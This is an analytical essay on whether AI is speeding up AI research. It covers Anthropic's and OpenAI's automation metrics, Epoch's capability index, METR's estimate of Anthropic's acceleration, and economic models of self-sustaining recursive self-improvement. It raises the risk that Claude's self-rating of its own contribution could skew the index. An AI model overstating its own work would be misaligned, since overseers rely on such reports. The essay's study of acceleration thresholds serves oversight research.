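Anthropic and OpenAI have begun publishing measures of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates different kinds of research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

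Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the whole index.

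Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. Suppose 100 tasks each need an hour of a person's attention while AI collaborates, and 26 of them then move up to "leads". The index would be 26 per cent however long people spend supervising those 26 tasks, but they would save 4 per cent of their time if each took 50 minutes to supervise and 24 per cent if each took five.

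A jump from almost nothing to 26 per cent in six months can also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. Many tasks may have been just below the boundary between two levels, so a modest improvement could have moved them across it at once.

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeeded. By that measure, success on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Engineers choose which tasks to give the agent, and Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can affect these success rates in the short term.

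### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had achieved its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements.

OpenAI measures success with an AI classifier that examines its researchers' sessions with agents and sorts the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but it means that researchers can't necessarily leave agents alone even on tasks that succeed. The results also exclude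 sessions with unclear outcomes, and research without a clear right answer is probably harder for agents.

Other figures measure how heavily researchers use the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation ran its agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Eight hours spent on a failed idea add as much to that total as eight hours spent solving an important problem.

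At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company notes that the number rose alongside use of its coding agent, Codex, but that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. The added computing power might have led researchers to run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI's evidence on requests for help relates more directly to the length of a research cycle. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its regular help sessions. If an agent fixes a broken experiment in minutes, the researcher doesn't have to wait for a colleague. OpenAI has not published how long those waits used to be or how long it now takes to get from an idea to a result.

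### Why activity, output and progress come apart

Anthropic's October study found that, by August, its employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of each session waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, even an agent that did its own part instantly could make such a session only 1.25 times as fast. Some of this waiting does no harm because the person is working with another agent, but it shows that agents are often idle while people are busy.

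Directing the agents also takes work. The share of sessions that went into setting up, instructing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions would have taken more than half the working week. An engineer who used to spend 10 per cent of the week reviewing code would need 80 per cent to review eight times as much at the same pace. The alternatives are to let changes wait, read less carefully or give some of the checking to AI. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change, but it found in a test that this automatic review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public service.

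More finished code does not necessarily speed up progress either. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If researchers already test their most promising ideas first, doubling the number of experiments will mostly add weaker ones. Running more experiments shortens the research cycle only if the useful result arrives sooner.

Total activity can stay the same while the most important work slows down. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning work devoted to Astra-class models, the company's strongest, fell by 59 per cent. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by moving freed capacity to other models, so the total for this work barely changed.

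## Whether AI and chip progress are speeding up overall

If AI shortens research cycles across a field, the field's results should improve faster each year, and a chart of them should bend upwards. The chart counts only what worked, so failed experiments and useless code can't inflate it as they inflate records of activity. But other changes, such as a larger budget, can also bend the line. AI can also speed up research without bending the line, if the speedup only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

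### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 because a single benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once they all answer nearly everything correctly. Each model's score combines at least four benchmark results, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks.

The method, item response theory, is common in school testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, b. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula for a mathematics index built on the same principle:

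chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a is larger for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. With a = 1, a model has a 50 per cent chance on a question that matches its ability and an 88 per cent chance on one that is two units easier. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so a model doesn't have to take every test. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

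All the other scores are estimates. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also change between editions, as with Gemini 3 Pro, which had 153.99 in Epoch AI's earlier table and 153.06 in the September data.

### The bend of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90 per cent. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier pace is too. The faster pace has continued. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18, and the September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

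AI is very unlikely to have caused this change in trend by doing research. Until February 2025, about ten months after the trend changed, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged at Anthropic.

A better explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

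Epoch AI cannot separate the effect of reasoning itself from the effects of two changes that came at about the same time. Laboratories began using much more reinforcement learning in the later stages of training and let models use more computing power for each answer. The extra computing power costs money every time the model runs, and higher scores from paying for longer answers do not show that research cycles became shorter.

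The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no bend. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each task and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real bend could be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did bend focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

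### How large a speed-up has to be before it shows

On a trend of 15 points a year, the best score rises by 7.5 points in six months. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the score would rise by another 7.5 points in that time. A 10 per cent speed-up would add only 0.75 points, less than the 0.93-point change in Gemini 3 Pro's score between editions.

Individual models also scatter around the trend. For a record-setting model released on 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. A record would therefore have to beat the trend by about 5.5 points to look unusual. The table shows how long different speed-ups would take to produce a lead of that size.

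| Progress speed-up | Extra points after six months | Months until the lead reaches 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 44 |
| 1.4 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 1.9 | 6.75 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 7.5 | 4 |

Several consecutive records above the line would be convincing sooner than a single one. However, faster research raises the score only when a laboratory releases the resulting model, which adds months to every row of the table. The ECI could therefore show a doubling within a year, but a 10 per cent speed-up would go undetected for several years, even though it would be very valuable to a laboratory.

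### The line since coding agents arrived

AI agents took over much of the coding at the leading laboratories during 2025 and 2026, so a second acceleration in that period would be more interesting than the first. Whether the public scores show one depends on where one splits the data. The table splits Epoch AI's September data at three different models and compares the average pace before and after each. The ratios are rough because they use only the first, middle and last scores of each series.

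| Series | Split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reasoning model from any company, September 2024 to June 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| The same | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, February 2024 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

Moving the split by two months changes the estimate from no acceleration to a 40 per cent acceleration. GPT-5 Pro scored barely higher than GPT-5, so a trend line that starts from GPT-5 Pro begins at a low point.

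Anthropic's ratio is higher partly because the company was catching up. Claude 3 Opus was the best model in the index when it came out in February 2024, but by September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5. Fable 5 took the lead back in June 2026. A company that falls behind and then recovers will show an acceleration even if the field advances at a constant pace. The ratio also depends on the end date. Counting the 12 weeks up to 1 September lowers it from 1.7 to 1.3, because no later Anthropic model in the data beat Fable 5.

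### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Redwood Research describes as AI progress going twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling what staff produce. Redwood Research guesses that even if AI made every researcher's labour four times as fast, progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

The company applies the test with its own version of the ECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, this index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores, joined at a breakpoint, and divides the second slope by the first:

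slope ratio = points a year after the breakpoint / points a year before it

A ratio of 2 would mean that the rate of progress had doubled. *Section 2*, by hugobowne, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Most of that range is above 2, but the test also requires that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic concluded that it had not, partly because it could trace the gains to advances by human researchers.

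That reason does not rule out a contribution from AI, because a person can have the decisive idea and still reach it months sooner if an AI agent ran the experiments. To rule it out, Anthropic would need to know when its researchers would have had the idea without AI, and outsiders cannot see how the company judged this.

Anthropic said in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same for that model, stating that the company's own measurements had not found AI doubling the speed of its work in a "sustained" way and that external testing was consistent with this. The word "sustained" matters because one unusually good model can push the slope ratio above 2 for a few months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* makes the same point about another possible acceleration,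 noting that a jump in results may be a single data point or come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company cannot repeat.

### METR's estimate from inside the company

Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 report, METR published a less reassuring assessment. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and had conducted about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

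The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the assessment, reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gave 1.4, the same as the middle row of the table above. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, on which progress is easiest to measure.

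METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which The Indian Express also reports. Todd's second explanation therefore does not fit this acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, while other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

These figures allow a rough calculation of AI's share. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, it added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. Without the extra help from AI, progress would have run at 1.18 times the old pace, so the speed-up due to AI is:

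1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61

At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 / 1.36, or 2.06, so a doubling caused by AI is possible, but only if the true value is near the upper end. The calculation compares October 2026 with a period when researchers already had some help from AI. The speed-up would be larger compared with no AI at all, and part of the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold may come from people using different baselines.

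METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' investigation, went further and said that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the acceleration is much easier to see when the chart includes unreleased models.

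When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model did not cross the threshold. The same blogger disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, arguing that nobody who accepts METR's estimate could be confident that the model falls short. However, METR's estimate includes a newer, unreleased internal model, so it doesn't cover quite the same systems as Anthropic's decision.

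Readers cannot settle this question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show rivals how to go faster. He also says that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine, and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

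### Growth that computing power does not explain

Capability scores rise partly because companies train models with more computing power. To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

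The cleanest way to measure this is to fix a target and keep retraining. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 because of better algorithms. Spread evenly over seven years, that is:

700^(1/7) = 2.55 times a year

Retraining the largest models this way is too expensive, so researchers estimate their gains in algorithmic efficiency by dividing the total improvement by the increase in compute. Suppose a laboratory's new model is as good as last year's methods would have produced with 12 times the compute, but the laboratory used only 4 times as much. The remaining factor of 3 is counted as algorithmic efficiency. If the laboratory actually used 5 times as much compute, the factor drops to 2.4. The factor also includes gains from better training data and from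 practice on questions like those in the benchmarks.

Estimates of the yearly gain therefore differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates a gain of about 3 times a year, using models published between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates go as high as 10 times. These estimates use different models, targets and methods, so the difference between them does not show that progress sped up. The 2012–2023 period also ended before AI agents could do research, so the estimate from Ho et al. can serve as a baseline but cannot show any effect of AI.

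*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the gain from some methods, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depends on scale. A method might save half the compute on a small model and nine tenths on a large one. A company that moved from small models to large ones would then see measured efficiency rise fivefold without any new idea. A bend in this series could therefore come from bigger budgets, which the measure is supposed to exclude. Small tests such as the GPT-2 one avoid that problem but may miss the methods that matter most at full size.

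The figures that could show whether progress has recently sped up are private. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI labs among the biggest unknowns in the field and ask companies to publish it.

### Chip projects have not become visibly shorter

Chip design has no equivalent of the ECI, but surveys of engineers show roughly how projects are going. If AI were shortening the cycle, fewer projects should run late, verification should take less time, and more chips should work the first time. In the 2026 Siemens EDA survey, most projects still ran late, verification still took about half of project time, and first-silicon success had fallen from around 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

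A fall that large could cancel a considerable saving in design time. If every chip that fails the first time needs one six-month respin, the average delay is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 months at a 30 per cent first-time success rate and 5.7 months at 5 per cent. AI would have to save six weeks elsewhere to keep the average cycle from getting longer.

The decline does not show that AI has made chip design worse, because chips have also become more complex and Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024. The survey also covers projects that began when AI tools could do far less. A chip that came back from the factory in early 2026 after a 24-month project was specified in early 2024, so surveys from 2028 onwards will be a better test of today's agents.

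Shorter intervals between generations of the same product are another possible sign of faster progress. Google's TPU tape-outs came at steady 13-month intervals, but the series ends in 2022, too early to show the effect of language models. OpenAI's nine-month schedule for Jalapeño is recent, but the chip has no predecessor for comparison. A company can also release chips more often by running two design teams in parallel, even if each chip takes as long as before. None of these figures shows that the research cycle for chips is getting shorter.

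### More researchers for the same progress

The chip industry's history also shows that steady progress can hide a large change in the research effort behind it. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

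Cunningham and colleagues express the same finding as an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new improvements grows when the technology is 1 per cent better and research effort stays the same. In semiconductors, as in agriculture, this elasticity is well below 1. If it were 0.5, for instance, a fourfold better technology would yield improvements only twice as large, so its growth rate would halve. To keep the old rate, the industry would have to double the effect of its research effort.

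AI could supply some of that extra effort. An eighteenfold increase over roughly four decades is about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, a tool that made every chip researcher 40 per cent more productive would keep Moore's law going for five years without more staff, and transistor counts would grow at the same rate as before.

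## Separating AI's contribution from that of people and computing power

The leading AI laboratories adopted coding agents while hiring quickly and buying much more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the laboratories' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Any of these three changes could explain a laboratory's faster progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. Economists know how to calculate such a share, but they need figures that the laboratories have not published.

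### Adding up the inputs

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output among the inputs that produced it. Economists use it to ask, for example, how much of a country's growth came from more workers and how much from more machines. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI research by combining three inputs into a single quantity, research effort. The inputs are staff (L), experiment compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI agents for research (K). Research effort grows at the average of their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending:

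g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Each S is a share of spending. Each g is a yearly growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm, so a threefold rise counts as ln 3, or 1.10.

An input's share of spending can serve as its weight if laboratories spend sensibly. This means managers move money towards whichever input brings the most benefit per dollar, until an extra dollar would bring the same benefit wherever it was spent. One per cent more of an input that accounts for 60 per cent of spending then adds about 0.6 per cent to research effort. If managers misjudge the benefits, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than what each input actually contributes.

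The table works through an invented laboratory.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a year | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | 2.5-fold | 0.27 |
| Experiment compute | 60% | 3.3-fold | 0.72 |
| Inference compute for research | 10% | 10-fold | 0.23 |
| Research effort | 100% | 3.4-fold | 1.22 |

Inference compute accounts for 19 per cent of the growth here. If it took up 40 per cent of spending, with staff at 20 and experiments at 40, it would account for 58 per cent of the growth. The result depends heavily on inference's share of spending, which outsiders don't know. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. They quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent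 or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

The other inputs are only slightly better known. Published headcounts include sales and legal staff as well as researchers. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, by one estimate, but that estimate dates from 2024, before agents did much of the work.

A laboratory could avoid using the shares by subtracting price growth from the growth of its total research budget. If the budget doubles while prices fall by a quarter on average, the laboratory is buying about 2.7 times as much research effort (2/0.75). However, no existing price index suits AI research, in which computing gets rapidly cheaper and salaries do not.

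### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Growth accounting works well for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on whether the inputs can replace each other. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. AI labour could substitute for the compute used in experiments if agents chose experiments so well that a laboratory could run fewer. The two are complements if every promising idea must eventually go through a large training run.

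Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 indicate complements. If computing power (K) and labour (L) start out equally important, a standard formula for research effort is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

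At σ = 1 this becomes √(K × L), and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of K and L. The table shows how much research effort grows if a laboratory adds labour but no computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

The effect of adding AI labour depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double research effort. If σ is 2.58, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort 35-fold.

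Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how laboratories had responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two were easy to swap, laboratories should have bought far more computing power per employee. The data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The basic model is:

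ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, which means that when pay doubled relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee rose about sixfold. On this evidence, labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

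But as leading models grow, a realistic test of a new method needs more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another model, which uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The number of experiments a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. If the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level while each experiment needs 100 times as much of it, an experiment costs ten times as much as before. The frontier-experiment model gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this model labour and experiments are almost perfect complements.

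Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the basic model were correct. However, the frontier-experiment model rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would not matter as long as the true one stayed constant. But a constant fraction also means that the number of frontier experiments, which the model is meant to explain, never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much computing power as its final training runs, although this estimate and the press report may define training differently.

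The basic estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way, σ fell to 0.89, which would make labour and computing power complements. With only the data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. The data also cover only human labour, so applying the result to AI agents assumes that they need experiments as much as people do. An agent that was better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones would need less computing power.

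Until someone settles this question, even a complete set of accounts might not yield a single figure for AI's share. Suppose that AI labour and experiment compute are perfect complements, and a laboratory doubles its research effort by doubling both. Doubling either one alone would have gained nothing, so the whole gain could be credited to AI or, equally, to computing power. If σ were 1 instead, each would contribute a factor of 1.41, and the two would multiply to 2.

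### When progress would sustain itself

AI's contribution matters most if it can keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and show that it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

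The first term, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort is 1 per cent higher, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The middle term measures how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable, and the last measures how much more capable models become when training methods improve. The terms form a loop, because better methods lead to better models, which do more research and find better methods.

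The usual way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe this method as naive and suitable only for rough estimates. Leaving out an input can distort the result. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while staff doubles. Counting staff alone gives a return of ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. If experiment compute makes up half of research effort and grows 3.3-fold, the return is only 1.16. The data often can't show which inputs to include. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming research input has no effect.

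Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because one estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and both staff and computing power have grown about threefold. They set the last term at 6.5. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.72-fold (a rise of 1 in natural logarithms), and the calculation assumes that better methods work just like more computing power. The middle term is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

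1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

For each round of improvement to be as large as the last, one extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Methods that are 1 per cent better raise the score by 0.065 points. At the 15 per cent threshold, that raises research effort by 1 per cent, which makes methods another 1 per cent better. Above the threshold, each round is larger than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive to reach the threshold.

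The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies such as METR's 2025 trial had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, the gain per point is:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

That is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15. The comparison is rough because the survey was about Mythos Preview, while the score is for Opus 4.8.

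AI can contribute substantially even below the threshold. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in methods leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. AI would more than double the eventual effect of any improvement that people made, although each chain of improvements would die out.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also accounts for the time each round takes, from an improvement in AI to the resulting gain in research productivity. If each improvement leads to one that is 1.2 times as large, and a round takes six months, the effect can grow by at most 44 per cent a year, however much staff and computing power the laboratory adds. Shortening the research cycle would raise that limit. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.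 A laboratory can speed up by buying more computing power without strengthening the loop, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may be too slow to notice.

### How easily the verdict changes

Some researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. On that estimate, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.10, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per ECI point. A fourfold uplift then exceeds the threshold, which reverses the earlier result. A twofold uplift, at the upper end of METR's survey of technical workers, gives only 4 per cent and still falls short.

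Research effort may also have grown more than threefold, because laboratories now run so many agents. That would raise the threshold, since the same efficiency gain would have taken more effort. The table combines the two uncertainties, using fivefold growth in effort as an example.

| Efficiency growth a year | Effort growth a year | Gain needed per ECI point | With a fourfold uplift (9%) | With a twofold uplift (4%) |
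|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | Falls short | Falls short |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | Exceeds | Falls short |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% | Falls short | Falls short |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 11% | Falls short | Falls short |

The second row is also hard to reconcile with the ECI. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Each 2.72-fold increase in compute or efficiency adds 6.5 points, so 4.5-fold growth in compute adds about 10 points a year and a threefold gain in efficiency adds 7, for a total of 17. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, reasonably close to that total. A tenfold gain in efficiency would add 15 points on its own, for a total of 25.

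Efficiency could still be growing tenfold if the training compute of the best models had almost stopped growing. Alternatively, the value of 6.5 could be too high. A value of 3.9 would match the actual trend and put the threshold at 12 per cent, which a fourfold uplift does not reach. To find out which is right, researchers would need to know how much training compute leading models have used since 2024, but few laboratories publish this.

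The uplift figures probably also overstate the middle term, because they cover people's output, while research effort also includes experiments. If a fourfold uplift raised research effort only 1.75-fold, in line with Redwood Research's guess about progress, the gain per point would be 3.5 per cent. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the uplift grew from two to four over the last four of those points, the latest gain would be about 17 per cent per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing.

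They also suggest a way to estimate the middle term without asking anyone about productivity. Older studies imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the gain in research effort. With a share of 10 per cent, the gain is 1.5 to 3 per cent per point. For the gain to reach 15 per cent, inference would have to take up half of all research spending if a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more compute, and all of it if the figure is 15 per cent. If a laboratory published inference's share of its research spending, outsiders could estimate much better how close it was to the threshold.

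A newer calibration, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a result closer to the threshold for an intelligence explosion. It sets two conditions, one for how fast AI takes over new kinds of task and one for how fast it gets more work out of each unit of inference compute. Both returns must exceed 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07 respectively. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. According to the paper, this figure should not be treated as a probability, because the simulations reflect only the spread of published estimates. Efficiency growth accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

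The return of 1.07 is efficiency growth of 0.92 divided by staff growth of 0.86, both in logarithms. The model deliberately leaves out experiment compute. If experiment compute made up half of research effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, the return would be 0.90 and the condition would not be met.

Even a loop above the threshold could stall. If AI improves only one of two steps that each use half of a model's training compute, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts for this reason, because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than others.

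In a note published by METR, two of the researchers behind the original calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better models on algorithmic progress, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculations are more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

### What laboratories could measure

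*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects of that automation. Several concern safety and human oversight. The table covers the six that would help most in separating AI's contribution from that of people and computing power.

| Measurement | What it would help to identify | Why it could mislead | Cost and secrecy |
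|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by use | Growth of inference for research, apart from experiments and service to customers | More efficient models do the same work with less computing power | Laboratories track most of it already but must classify the jobs; highly sensitive |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | It also rises with bigger training runs or dearer chips | Simple accounting; moderately sensitive |
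| Researchers by team and seniority | Growth in human effort | Hiring can rise because AI makes people more valuable | Mostly in personnel records; moderately to highly sensitive |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks AI has taken over | Software cannot see thinking done away from the screen | Needs new software and raises privacy concerns |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | It does not show who or what caused the gain | May need extra training runs; not very sensitive |
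| Trials of people, AI, and both together | The causal effect of AI on chosen tasks | Test tasks may not resemble real research | Experts are expensive to recruit; not very sensitive |

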